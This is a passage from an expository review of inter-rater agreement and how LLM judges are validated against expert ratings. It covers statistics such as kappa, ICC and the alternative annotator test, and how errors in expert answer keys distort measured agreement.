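A gap of 0.45 is fairly small. The model's variances imply that overall scores typically differ from the average by about a point, so much of the disagreement must be present in the criterion scores. People who disagree about whether a review's claims are well supported will disagree about the review even if they weigh support equally. But the measure may miss some differences in values. Padding raised the scores for understanding by 0.25 points, though repeating a summary shows no further understanding. This suggests some people form a general impression first and then choose criterion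 scores to match it. If so, a single rule could predict their overall scores quite well even if they valued very different things.

The gap also includes carelessness, and the analyses overlap in other ways. For example, an author's annoyance at a rejection affects both the disagreement rate and the model's offset or remainder. The results therefore can't be added up into a complete account of why people disagree.

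### Do checklists and training help?

Raters using the same detailed checklist can still disagree. In *Inter-rater agreement and reliability of the COSMIN Checklist*, Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010) tested a checklist that an international panel had developed for judging studies of health questionnaires. They sent each of 88 raters three of 75 articles and a manual, but gave them no training. Percent agreement was above 80%, which the researchers considered appropriate, on 68% of the checklist's 114 items. But kappa was below 0.40 for 61% of the items and above 0.75 for only 6%.

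Skewed answers can lower kappa, but this explains only part of the contrast. Kappa was below 0.40 on 70 items, but only 32 items had more than 75% of their ratings in a single category.

The percent agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Mokkink and colleagues counted everyone who gave the most common answer as agreeing, so when two of three raters gave the same answer, agreement was 67%. Three people who answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would average 75% on this measure.

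The researchers give several reasons why people disagreed. Some items, such as whether a study had "any important flaws", require the rater's own judgement. Others depend on information that articles often leave out, and raters probably guessed instead of marking these items as unclear. Raters may also have followed their own standards instead of the panel's. Kappa was zero for the item on whether the measure used for comparison is a reasonable gold standard. The panel had decided that even the SF-36, a widely used health questionnaire, doesn't qualify, but many researchers treat it as a gold standard.

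Mokkink and colleagues recommend that teams get some training, decide in advance how to handle items that require judgement, and have two people rate each article and then agree on one answer. The evidence that such steps work is encouraging but not clear-cut. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, had experts rate 30 peer reviews using another team's guidelines. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for overall quality. Breaking quality down into twelve aspects did not produce agreement, with alphas ranging from −0.32 for fairness to 0.27 for sentiment. The article gives an average of 0.18 for these aspects, but that figure ignores the minus signs, and the listed values average almost exactly zero.

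The researchers then wrote new guidelines with detailed definitions and examples, and trained a third rater to use them. Alpha averaged 0.55 on the three main criteria. But two of the three raters had written the guidelines and refined them by discussing the same 30 reviews. Other people rating new reviews might agree less.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) has a better test of whether new people can apply written standards consistently, although its standards concern the quality of information sources rather than evaluations. Two experts who had not helped write the standards independently applied them to about 150 new cases. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.83 for classifying the type of source and 0.69 on the other standard, just above the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

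The highest agreement about evaluations comes from James Madison University in the United States, where academic programmes report every year on how they assess their students' learning. Trained raters score these reports on a rubric with 14 elements, each describing what earns a given score. Orem (2012), in *Demonstrating validity evidence of meta-assessment scores using generalizability theory*, tested how much the scores depend on the rater. When two faculty members scored a report and averaged their results over all 14 elements, their reliability was 0.88, on a measure closely related to the ICC. For two graduate students with advanced training in assessment, it was 0.91.

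These figures are averages over two people and many elements, so they aren't comparable with Wingate's results for single standards. Orem's breakdown of the graduate students' scores allows a fairer comparison. The ICC for one rater on a single element works out at about 0.62.

| What people judged | Who judged it | ICC for one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest standard (Wingate) | Students, practitioners and scholars, not calibrated | 0.01 | 396 |
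| Overall quality of a peer review (Goldberg and colleagues) | Volunteer external reviewers | 0.34 | 8 |
| One element of an assessment report (Orem) | Trained graduate students | 0.62 | 3 |

Differences in strictness accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the scores the graduate students gave on a single element, compared with 15% for the external reviewers at NeurIPS. Training may well have helped, but the university's raters had other advantages. Their rubric was designed for one kind of report at one institution, and the people writing the reports knew what it would cover. Wingate's raters applied general standards to reports written for other purposes, and of the 29 standards, they agreed least on conflict of interest. No one has tested how much training alone would have improved their agreement. Orem also warns that the scores may partly reflect how well a report is written.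 A programme that assesses its students well but describes its work badly could get a low score from every rater.

### Errors or differences in values?

Better information or training should help when people disagree because some of them are wrong, but when they disagree because they value different things, training them to give the same answer just imposes one set of values on everyone. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether a person would withdraw the judgement after learning all the relevant facts.

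By this test, the effect of padding is an error, because someone who saw both versions side by side could hardly defend giving the longer one a higher score for coverage. But each evaluator saw only one version, so we can tell that the group made errors but not which individuals did. An evaluator who gave a padded review a 5 might have given the original a 5 too.

Lack of knowledge also causes errors. In *ReviewScore* (2025), annotators judged whether individual points in peer reviews were misinformed, and alpha was only 0.49. The researchers traced most of the disagreements to annotators whose research was far from the paper's topic. Something similar probably happened to Wingate's raters. Whether an evaluator had a conflict of interest is largely a factual question, but the raters didn't have the information they needed to answer it.

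Research on grant proposals suggests the opposite explanation. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that reviewers disagree mainly because they emphasise different aspects of quality, not because they are incompetent. Its evidence is that the differences between reviewers are often systematic rather than random. But errors can be systematic too, since a reviewer who doesn't understand statistics will consistently underrate proposals that depend on them.

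Asking judges about facts and importance separately makes it easier to tell which of the two they disagree about. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the reviews of 82 scientific papers into 2,960 criticisms. They asked 45 scientists whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant. If two scientists disagree about whether a paper has a flaw, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree that the flaw exists and disagree about whether it matters, they may just have different priorities.

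The same study suggests that people can also disagree because they notice different flaws, even when they share the same values and hold no false beliefs. One human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points that another raised about the same paper. This may help to explain the results of two experiments that Kim and colleagues describe. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Organisers could test this explanation by showing each committee the other's reviews and asking it to decide again. Any remaining disagreements would be better evidence of different values, although some people might change their votes merely to avoid an argument.

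Half of the variation in the NeurIPS evaluators' scores was in the remainder, and the study can't show how much of that was error. Each person scored a given review only once, so we can't tell a passing mood from a lasting preference. Having people score the same reviews again a few weeks later would separate the two. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers were inconsistent when they rated the same idea twice, which suggests that a good part of the remainder could be the same kind of inconsistency.

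Even a perfectly stable preference could rest on a mistake, and finding out requires asking people for their reasons. Some of the COSMIN raters who ticked "yes" to accept the SF-36 as a gold standard may have done so because they hadn't read the manual closely, and others because they had read it and thought the panel was wrong.

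## How do experts' judgements stand in for a ground truth?

When there is no correct answer to check an evaluation against, researchers usually ask experts and treat their collective verdict as correct. The argument is that experts know more, notice more and have seen more cases, so their agreement is the best guide available. David Hume made a classic version of this argument in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste".

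Hume accepted that beauty depends on how people respond to a work, but he denied that all responses are equally good. He thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. A critic can go wrong through dull perception, lack of practice, having few works to compare, prejudice, or failing to understand the work's purpose. Hume's "true judges" have none of these failings, and he took their joint verdict to be the standard. He didn't expect them to agree about everything, and he considered some differences blameless, such as a young reader preferring Ovid and an older one Tacitus.

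### Who picks the experts?

Using experts' judgements as the standard looks circular. If a poem is good because good critics admire it, and critics are good because they admire good poems, any group could declare its members the true judges and cite their verdicts as proof.

Hume called the question of how to recognise true judges "embarrassing", but replied that it is a question of fact. We can find out whether someone has read widely or has a stake in the outcome without first deciding whether the poem is good. The philosopher Peter Kivy developed this reply in 1967, pointing out that people also show good sense, delicacy and freedom from prejudice outside the arts. Hume illustrates his view with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Bystanders laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds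 an old key on a leather thong.

This avoids the circularity, but showing that people have certain traits doesn't show that people with those traits judge well. The wine tasters could prove themselves only because there was a key in the cask. The external reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment by Goldberg and colleagues presumably had plenty of training and practice, but they gave higher scores to reviews padded with repetition.

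Jerrold Levinson, another philosopher, suggested in 2002 that works which have lasted can fill the gap. Readers in very different times and places have admired Homer, which is a historical fact rather than the verdict of a chosen panel. Critics who appreciate such works have given some evidence of good taste, so we have a reason to listen to them about newer works. An editor could similarly favour reviewers whose past criticisms held up, but few evaluators have a record of that kind. The verdict of a single period is a weaker test. Hume's other example of an obvious absurdity was ranking John Bunyan as Joseph Addison's equal, but today Bunyan is probably the more admired of the two.

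Researchers who validate LLM judges mostly choose experts by their credentials and then screen them. For their study of 54 LLM judges, Han and colleagues recruited people with a degree, relevant expertise and experience of similar work. They trained them on model examples and kept only those who reached 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. Someone must already have decided which scores were right to measure that accuracy, which is reasonable here because the task was to compare an answer with a reference answer. If a journal screened people this way to judge the importance of research, it would mostly select those who shared the organisers' view, and their high agreement afterwards would be little evidence that their judgements were right.

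### Rating experts without an answer key

James Shanteau, David Weiss and colleagues proposed in the early 2000s to rate experts by their judgements alone. They reasoned that an expert should give different answers to different cases and the same answer when the same case comes up again. Their index, known as CWS after Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau, is a ratio:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

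Discrimination can be measured as the variance in a person's average score from case to case, and inconsistency as the average variance of their repeated scores for the same case. Suppose Dana and Eli each score three peer reviews twice, a month apart.

| | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 6.25 | 0.33 | 18.75 |
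| Eli | 4, 6 | 5, 3 | 6, 6 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

Dana and Eli both give an average score of 5, but Dana's scores separate the reviews clearly and Eli's hardly do. The comparison is fair only because they scored the same reviews, since anyone will separate cases more clearly when the cases differ more. Someone who gives every review a 5 would do well on a plain test of consistency but not on this index.

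A person who consistently applies a wrong rule also gets a high score. If Fay gives each review one point per hundred words, she gives different scores to reviews of different lengths and never changes her mind. Her inconsistency is therefore zero and her CWS is infinite, which is higher than Dana's. Weiss and Shanteau accepted that a high ratio is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Eli's low CWS can therefore be a reason to drop him from a panel, but Fay's high CWS isn't a reason to trust her.

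The problem is worse with LLM judges, because a model with its randomness turned off will usually repeat its own scores. A preference for longer answers may not be the most worrying wrong rule, since *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, 2026) found only a small verbosity bias in a group of LLM judges, at least under a single rubric for comparing pairs. But a judge could apply some other wrong rule just as consistently and still have a high CWS.

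### Checking an LLM judge against experts

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by having experts rate a sample of the items it will grade, without showing them its ratings. They combine the experts' ratings into reference labels, often by majority vote, or ask another expert to settle disagreements. They then measure how well the judge's ratings agree with the experts' and how well the experts agree with each other.

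*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used ten physicians' judgements in place of a ground truth. The physicians marked five language models' answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten marked the answers to the same 200 questions. For another 3,600 questions, two physicians marked the answers, and the tenth also did so when those two reached no majority. The physicians worked without discussion or calibration. Nine LLM judges then marked the same answers.

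Pairs of physicians agreed with an average kappa of 0.612, while the best LLM judge agreed with the physicians' consensus at 0.694. Comparing these two figures is unfair to the physicians, because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors and is therefore easier to agree with than a single person. When the researchers compared each physician with the consensus of the others, kappa was 0.709, slightly above the judge's.

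Two other studies show how much this can matter. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model and three people judged whether images and sentences matched. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images that an automatic judge had scored. They saw a reference explanation for each image, but not the judge's score or the experimental condition the image came from. All the figures below are kappas.

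| | Judge and majority | Judge and each person | Person and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* | 0.65 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.64–0.68 |
| *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* | 0.73 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.53 on average |

If we look only at agreement with the majority, both judges seem to match or beat the humans. On agreement with individual people, o3 does slightly worse than a human, while the other judge still does as well as one.

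In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two LLM judges to assess whether proposed scientific laws were valid, whether they recovered a hidden equation, and whether models had reproduced known formulas from memory. Five experts labelled a sample of 135 items for each of the three tasks. The judges' kappas with the experts' majority label were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, each within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. The agreement is high, but a majority of five is easier to match than one expert, so it doesn't quite show that the judges are as good as an expert.

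Han and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring each judge's kappa with each of their three experts separately and averaging the results. The experts' kappas with one another averaged 0.801. The researchers called a judge "human-like" if its kappa was within one standard deviation of that average and "super-consistent" if it was above that range. Because the kappas between the experts were very close, a judge could be called super-consistent with a kappa only slightly above their average. The four super-consistent models had kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, and hardly anyone using them would notice the difference from the experts' average.

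Agreement between experts also helps explain a judge's low score. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an LLM judge to classify what models do when a user disputes one of their claims. The judge agreed with an expert at only 0.52 on whether a model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. But a second expert, who saw neither set of labels, agreed with the first at only 0.54, so a second expert would have been little better than the judge, though neither would have been very dependable. Much of the difficulty lay in the fine distinctions, since merging the four categories into two raised the judge's agreement to 0.67.

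Sometimes experts disagree so much that matching them shows little. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts and an LLM judge rated whether sets of eligibility criteria were equivalent. Kappas between experts ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, and the judge's kappa of 0.69, for ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, fell within that range. When the question was yes-or-no, the judge's kappa was 0.29, with a standard deviation just as large. The researchers kept the 0–4 scale as their main measure because a yes-or-no verdict discards partial agreement. That makes sense for comparing systems, but someone who has to accept or reject individual criteria needs the yes-or-no verdict.

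A judge can also agree with people on one criterion but not on another. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) tested an LLM judge of meeting summaries against two annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators as closely as they agreed with each other on completeness, but not on conciseness or faithfulness. The annotators were checking lists of facts that the judge had drawn up, which made the labels easy to compare but meant that the annotators could hardly notice when the judge left out a fact.

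The choice of items affects the result too. Philipp and colleagues took 80% of their questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, because they expected these to contain more wrong answers. Such a sample measures how well a judge handles harder cases. To estimate how often the judge will agree with experts in everyday use, a team needs to sample everyday items at random or reweight the results to match them.

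Majority labels can also hide how judges handle uncertainty. The physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine LLM judges abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers. The consensus labels left out the physicians' abstentions, so the kappas don't credit a judge for abstaining when it is unsure.

Many studies skip much of this procedure. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies had no expert check the LLM judge, and the median number of experts was three.

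### The alternative annotator test

These comparisons don't establish how closely a judge has to match the experts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no answer. Under this test, a judge can replace a human annotator if it represents the rest of the group about as well as that annotator does. They recommend at least three annotators, because with two the test would show only which of them the judge resembles more.

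Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each mark 100 peer reviews as useful or not useful, and so does an LLM judge. We first leave out Ana and, for each review, compare the share of the remaining experts who agree with the judge to the share who agree with her. If Ben, Cara and the judge all chose "useful" and Ana did not, the judge scores 1 and Ana 0, so the judge is closer to the remaining experts. If Ben and Cara disagree, the judge and Ana each match one of them, which is a tie. We then repeat the comparison leaving out Ben, and again leaving out Cara. For numerical ratings, we would instead measure how far the judge's rating and the left-out expert's rating are from the remaining experts' ratings.

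Say the three experts all agree on 75 of 100 reviews, and the judge disagrees with them on 16 of those 75. On the other 25, one expert disagrees with the other two (Ana on 14, Ben on 9 and Cara on 2), and the judge always agrees with the majority.

| Expert left out | Judge closer | Tie | Expert closer | Judge at least as close | Expert at least as close | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 70 | 16 | 84% | 86% | 0.0007 |
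| Ben | 9 | 75 | 16 | 84% | 91% | 0.005 |
| Cara | 2 | 82 | 16 | 84% | 98% | 0.07 |

The judge is a little worse than every expert, but it is also much cheaper. The test therefore includes a margin, ε, for how much worse a judge may be. For each expert, we ask whether the evidence shows that the judge falls short by less than the margin. Let *d* be 1 for a review on which the expert is closer, 0 for a tie and −1 if the judge is closer. The test statistic is

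t = (mean of *d* − ε) / (standard deviation of *d* / √*n*)

where *n* is the number of reviews. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts. For Ben, the mean of *d* is (16 − 9)/100 = 0.07 and its standard deviation is about 0.50, so t = (0.07 − 0.20)/0.05 = −2.6. The p-value is about 0.005, which means that a result this favourable would be unlikely if the judge really fell short of Ben by 0.2 or more.

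Running three tests gives the judge three chances to win by luck, so the procedure corrects for this by requiring smaller p-values. Here the smallest must be below about 0.009 and the next below 0.018. The judge beats Ana and Ben but not Cara. Its winning rate is two out of three, which is above the required minimum of one half, so it can replace an expert.

Yet this judge contradicts the experts on more than a fifth of the reviews where they all agree. It agrees with individual experts 76% of the time on average, while they agree with each other 83% of the time. It passes because a margin of 0.2 is generous. With the margin of 0.1 that Calderon and colleagues suggest for crowd workers, it would not beat any of the experts.

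The margin has a similar effect on real data. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of values on ten datasets and found that nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. So whether a model passes depends heavily on a number the researcher picks. Setting a wider margin for experts makes economic sense because they cost the most to hire, but experts often do the work where mistakes matter most. Calderon and colleagues do allow researchers to take the harm from mistakes into account, and to require a higher winning rate when the stakes are high. A researcher could also fix the margin before seeing any results and report the results for other margins too.

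Calderon and colleagues tested six models, which are now old. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Success also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape, such as irregular borders. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt helped nearly every model.

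Experts rated summaries for consistency with the source text and gave 89% of them the top score. Worryingly, the small Mistral model passed the test because it also gave nearly everything the top score, and it did far better than models that used more of the scale. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare labels in such cases. They also warn that a judge can pass by outperforming weak annotators, so anyone using the test should report how well the humans agree.

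A practical drawback of the test is that the same annotators must label a good number of the same items, while many projects spread the work over a large pool of people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs only several labels per item, whoever gave them. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with, say, three human labels each, and replaces one label per item with the judge's. The judge passes if the mixed panel's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is reliably no more than a small margin below the all-human panel's.

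By default the margin is a tenth of the humans' disagreement. If their alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha has to be above 0.56. The margin therefore depends on the task, not on the price of the annotators, but the test is more lenient where people disagree more. For that reason, Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. With step-by-step reasoning prompts, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each judge used whichever of five prompting techniques suited it best, though trying five also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck.

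### How many labels are enough?

Expert labels are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) mentions that an oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour. Some fields also have few experts to hire. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for COBOL and other old programming languages.

Calderon and colleagues advise using at least 30 items. They find that 50 to 100 are usually enough with a margin of 0.2. A margin of 0.1 typically takes twice as many. Omar and colleagues also find that about 100 items are often enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition or measure.

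These numbers of labels are enough to reject a poor judge but not to measure a good one precisely. If a judge's true rate of agreement with experts is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 30 labels, 8 points with 100 and 4 points with 400. With 30 labels, the measured agreement could easily be anywhere from 66% to 94%.

A team that mainly wants to know how good a system is, rather than how good the judge is, can use experts' scores to correct the judge's. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 3.8 points. Experts score a random 50 of them, and the judge's average on those 50 is 0.4 points higher than the experts'. The corrected average for all 1,000 is then 3.4. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It gives a more precise estimate than the 50 expert scores alone, provided that the judge's scores correlate with the experts'. *How to Run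 Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

The same paper advises teams to tune the judge on different items from those used to check it. If a team keeps rewriting the judge's instructions until it matches 50 expert labels, its agreement on those 50 will be higher than on new items. The paper also recommends using a judge only when the dataset is too large to label by hand and human agreement would be at least "substantial", and otherwise labelling everything by hand or using a trusted automated metric. "Substantial" agreement is a much higher bar than the 0.2 that Omar and colleagues set. They ask whether a judge could replace one noisy human among several, which can be true even when the humans' labels don't measure anything well.

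Choosing carefully which items people label can make the labels more informative. Unell and colleagues wanted to estimate a judge's correlation with human scores across a whole dataset while having people label only a small part of it. A random selection might contain unusually easy or difficult items, so they used other LLMs, which can score the whole dataset cheaply, to look for a more typical selection.

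Suppose there are 1,000 summaries and enough money for doctors to score 50. Metric Match, a method for choosing which 50 they score, first draws 20 random sets of 50. Say the judge's correlation with the other models is 0.70 across all 1,000 summaries, 0.55 in one set and 0.69 in another. The second set looks more typical, so the doctors score that one. Compared with random selection, Metric Match reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. In a medical example, it saved up to $1,041.67.

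Metric Match assumes that a selection typical for the models is also typical for people. That could fail if the models share a blind spot, since a selection with too many or too few of the affected items might still be typical for all of them. The method beat random selection in 84% of comparisons when the aim was to estimate the correlation, but in only 65% when the aim was to decide whether a judge was above a minimum standard, which is the question many teams care about most.

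A team must also choose between labelling more items and getting more opinions on each one. With 300 labels, it could have one expert label 300 items or three experts label the same 100. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work by Dorner and Hardt which found that, under certain assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons, labelling more items can be better if the total number of labels is large enough. But with only one label per item, the team can't measure how well experts agree, so it can't tell whether a kappa of 0.5 means that the judge is poor or that the task is hard. Philipp and colleagues combined the two approaches. All ten of their physicians marked the 200 shared questions, which showed how well they agreed, and only two physicians at first marked each of the other 3,600.

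## When does agreement with experts mislead?

A judge's agreement with experts depends partly on how often the experts are right. Suppose experts label 100 criticisms of scientific papers as correct or incorrect, and 20 of their labels are wrong. A perfect judge would disagree with those 20 labels and so agree with the experts 80% of the time, while a judge that copied every label, including the mistakes, would agree 100% of the time.

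If the experts are right 80% of the time, a judge that is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of theirs will score 74%. It agrees with them when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

| Judge | How often it is right | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
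| Independent of the experts | 90% | 74% |
| Copies the experts | 80% | 100% |

The least accurate judge gets the highest score. In general, if the experts are right with probability *p* and an independent judge is right with probability *a*, then

agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

With *p* = 0.8 this comes to 0.2 + 0.6*a*, so a judge whose accuracy rises by ten percentage points gains only six points of agreement. Agreement still ranks independent judges correctly as long as the experts are right more than half the time. The ranking goes wrong when some judges share the experts' mistakes and others don't. Any judge that agrees with these experts on more than 80% of items must share some of their mistakes.

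Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. A judge that agrees with these experts on 74 of 100 items could be right on 94 of them, if it shares none of the experts' 20 mistakes, or on only 54, if it shares them all. A judge could realistically share these mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the labellers' biases and inconsistencies.

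### Errors in the answer key

Experts' mistakes can make a strong model look weak. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists and gave them to five AI agents. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The specialists supplied a key for answers, not for a judge's verdicts, but a judge scored on agreement with experts would similarly lose marks when it was right and they were wrong.

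Most of the problems had numerical answers that nobody could guess, so two people who make unrelated mistakes will almost never get the same wrong number. A match with the key is therefore much stronger evidence that an answer is correct than a match on a yes-or-no question. But a match can still mislead if both answers are wrong for the same reason, which is conceivable because some of the specialists used AI tools to solve their problems.

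*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports many more faulty keys and graders. Physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks, mostly ones that GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have failed. On the three benchmarks that drew on public sources, they blamed the benchmark or its automatic grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written questions about condensed matter, the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one. Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

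Checking only the apparent failures can overstate a judge's accuracy. In the example at the start, the independent judge disagrees with the experts on 26 items, and the experts are wrong on 18 of those. If the experts recheck all 26 and get every one right, the judge's score rises from 74% to 92%. This is slightly above its true accuracy of 90%, because the two items that both got wrong are never rechecked. The judge that copies the experts has no disagreements to recheck, so its score stays at 100%.

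For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the questions on which every one of Sol's attempts in a separate run had been marked wrong, and they removed the flawed ones. Flawed questions that Sol passed stayed in, so the corrected scores on those four benchmarks are probably a little too high. Reviewing a random sample of the questions Sol passed would show how much this matters.

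Researchers can also test marking criteria before grading models with them. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) reports applying the benchmark's criteria to the experts' own reference papers. Most papers got full marks, but one scored 50% and some failed criteria that the benchmark treats as blocking. Either the papers or the criteria fell short, which is useful to know before a model loses marks under the same criteria.

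### Noise in the experts' scores

An average of several experts' scores, like a majority vote, is easier to agree with than any one person's scores. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges rated answers to how-to questions for technicality and helpfulness, and three people rated each of 198 answers. For technicality, the LLM scores had a rank correlation of 0.557 with the average human score, while pairs of people had a correlation of only 0.307. For helpfulness, the figures were 0.423 and 0.147. Abeliuk and colleagues think averaging probably explains the gap.

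We can estimate how much of the gap this explains. If two people's scores correlate at *r*, one more person's scores should correlate with the average of three others at about

*r* × √(3 / (1 + 2*r*))

For technicality this gives 0.42, so 0.557 should be compared with 0.42, not 0.307. For helpfulness it gives 0.22. Averaging therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap for technicality and a little over a quarter of the gap for helpfulness. These figures are rough because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations.

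The judges may really be better than a single person at predicting what people think, since a model can be more consistent than a tired annotator. But for each quality, Abeliuk and colleagues reported the model that correlated best with the human ratings, which somewhat overstates how well the judges do.

Noise in experts' ratings can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then rated how comprehensive its reasoning was compared with the court's. The LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But each LLM judge's correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the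 LLM judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people, though the low correlations could partly reflect noise in the students' ratings.

That may be so, but the weak correlations are less damning than they look. Nearly all the students' ratings were near the top of the scale, and the students were within a point of each other 87% of the time, so there was little variation to predict. If we treat alpha as an intraclass correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.23 for the average of three students. Even a perfect judge of whatever the students were all responding to would then have a correlation of only about 0.48 (√0.23) with their average.

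The best judge's 0.33 is not far below that. The judges may have missed something the students saw, or the students' scores may have contained little signal. Testing on a set that includes some bad answers would help show which explanation is right.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

Experts can hardly be mistaken about which of two answers they prefer, so agreement with them is a good measure of a judge meant to predict their preferences. Agreement misleads when people treat it as evidence that the judge can recognise correct answers. Suppose a taxpayer asks about a filing deadline. One answer is friendly and well organised but gives the wrong date, and the other is curt but correct. Readers who don't know the deadline may well prefer the first answer, and a judge that agrees with them will choose the wrong date too.

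In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) note that several popular benchmarks validate LLM judges by their correlation with human preferences, which can depend on many things besides correctness. They instead had experts, including finance professionals, mark 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. An answer with any mistake counted as incorrect. The experts could use a reference solution and outside sources, but not chatbots.

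Even with the narrower question, three annotators were unanimous on only 54% of the answers. The researchers left out the 14% on which there was no consensus or most annotators were unsure. This was sensible if they wanted clear labels, but the study therefore shows only how judges perform on the clearer cases.

Preference data also can't show which of two judges is more accurate. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers, and the median kappa was only 0.217. The votes don't show which answers were correct, so the low kappa doesn't mean that the judges are bad at finding correct answers. A judge with a higher kappa would predict votes better but might not be more accurate.

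Even experts' careful ratings of quality may not track correctness. In the human rights study, the students' ratings of the model's reasoning were almost unrelated to whether it had predicted the court's ruling (a correlation of 0.08). Reasoning behind correct predictions scored 4.27 on average, and reasoning behind incorrect ones scored 4.20. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, since Raina and colleagues consider sound legal reasoning more important than a correct forecast. But someone who wanted a model to forecast rulings would learn almost nothing from them.

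### Averages that hide the difficult cases

Researchers often validate a judge by checking whether its scores for a range of AI systems correlate with human scores. A judge can easily pass this check when the systems differ widely in quality. Suppose experts give six systems scores of 20, 40, 60, 80, 81 and 82, and a judge gives them 20, 40, 60, 82, 81 and 80. The correlation across all six is above 0.99, but the judge ranks the experts' top three in reverse order.

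*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of systems with similar abilities and found that every judge's correlation with human judgements was very low. This is a serious problem for developers, who usually want to compare a model with a slightly different version of itself. Xu and colleagues also found that judges that compare every system with one fixed reference model ranked systems well only within certain ranges of ability, even when their overall correlation was high. One likely reason is that a weak reference model loses to every good system, so the comparisons can't show which good systems are better.

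Newer judges can still get rankings wrong. The nine systems in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* form 36 pairs. The reported rank correlations imply that two of the five judges put about 34 of these pairs in the same order as the voters, two others about 30, and the fifth only about 21. Each result is within the range we would expect if the judge's disagreements with the voters were scattered at random, so the judges need not have had any systematic bias.

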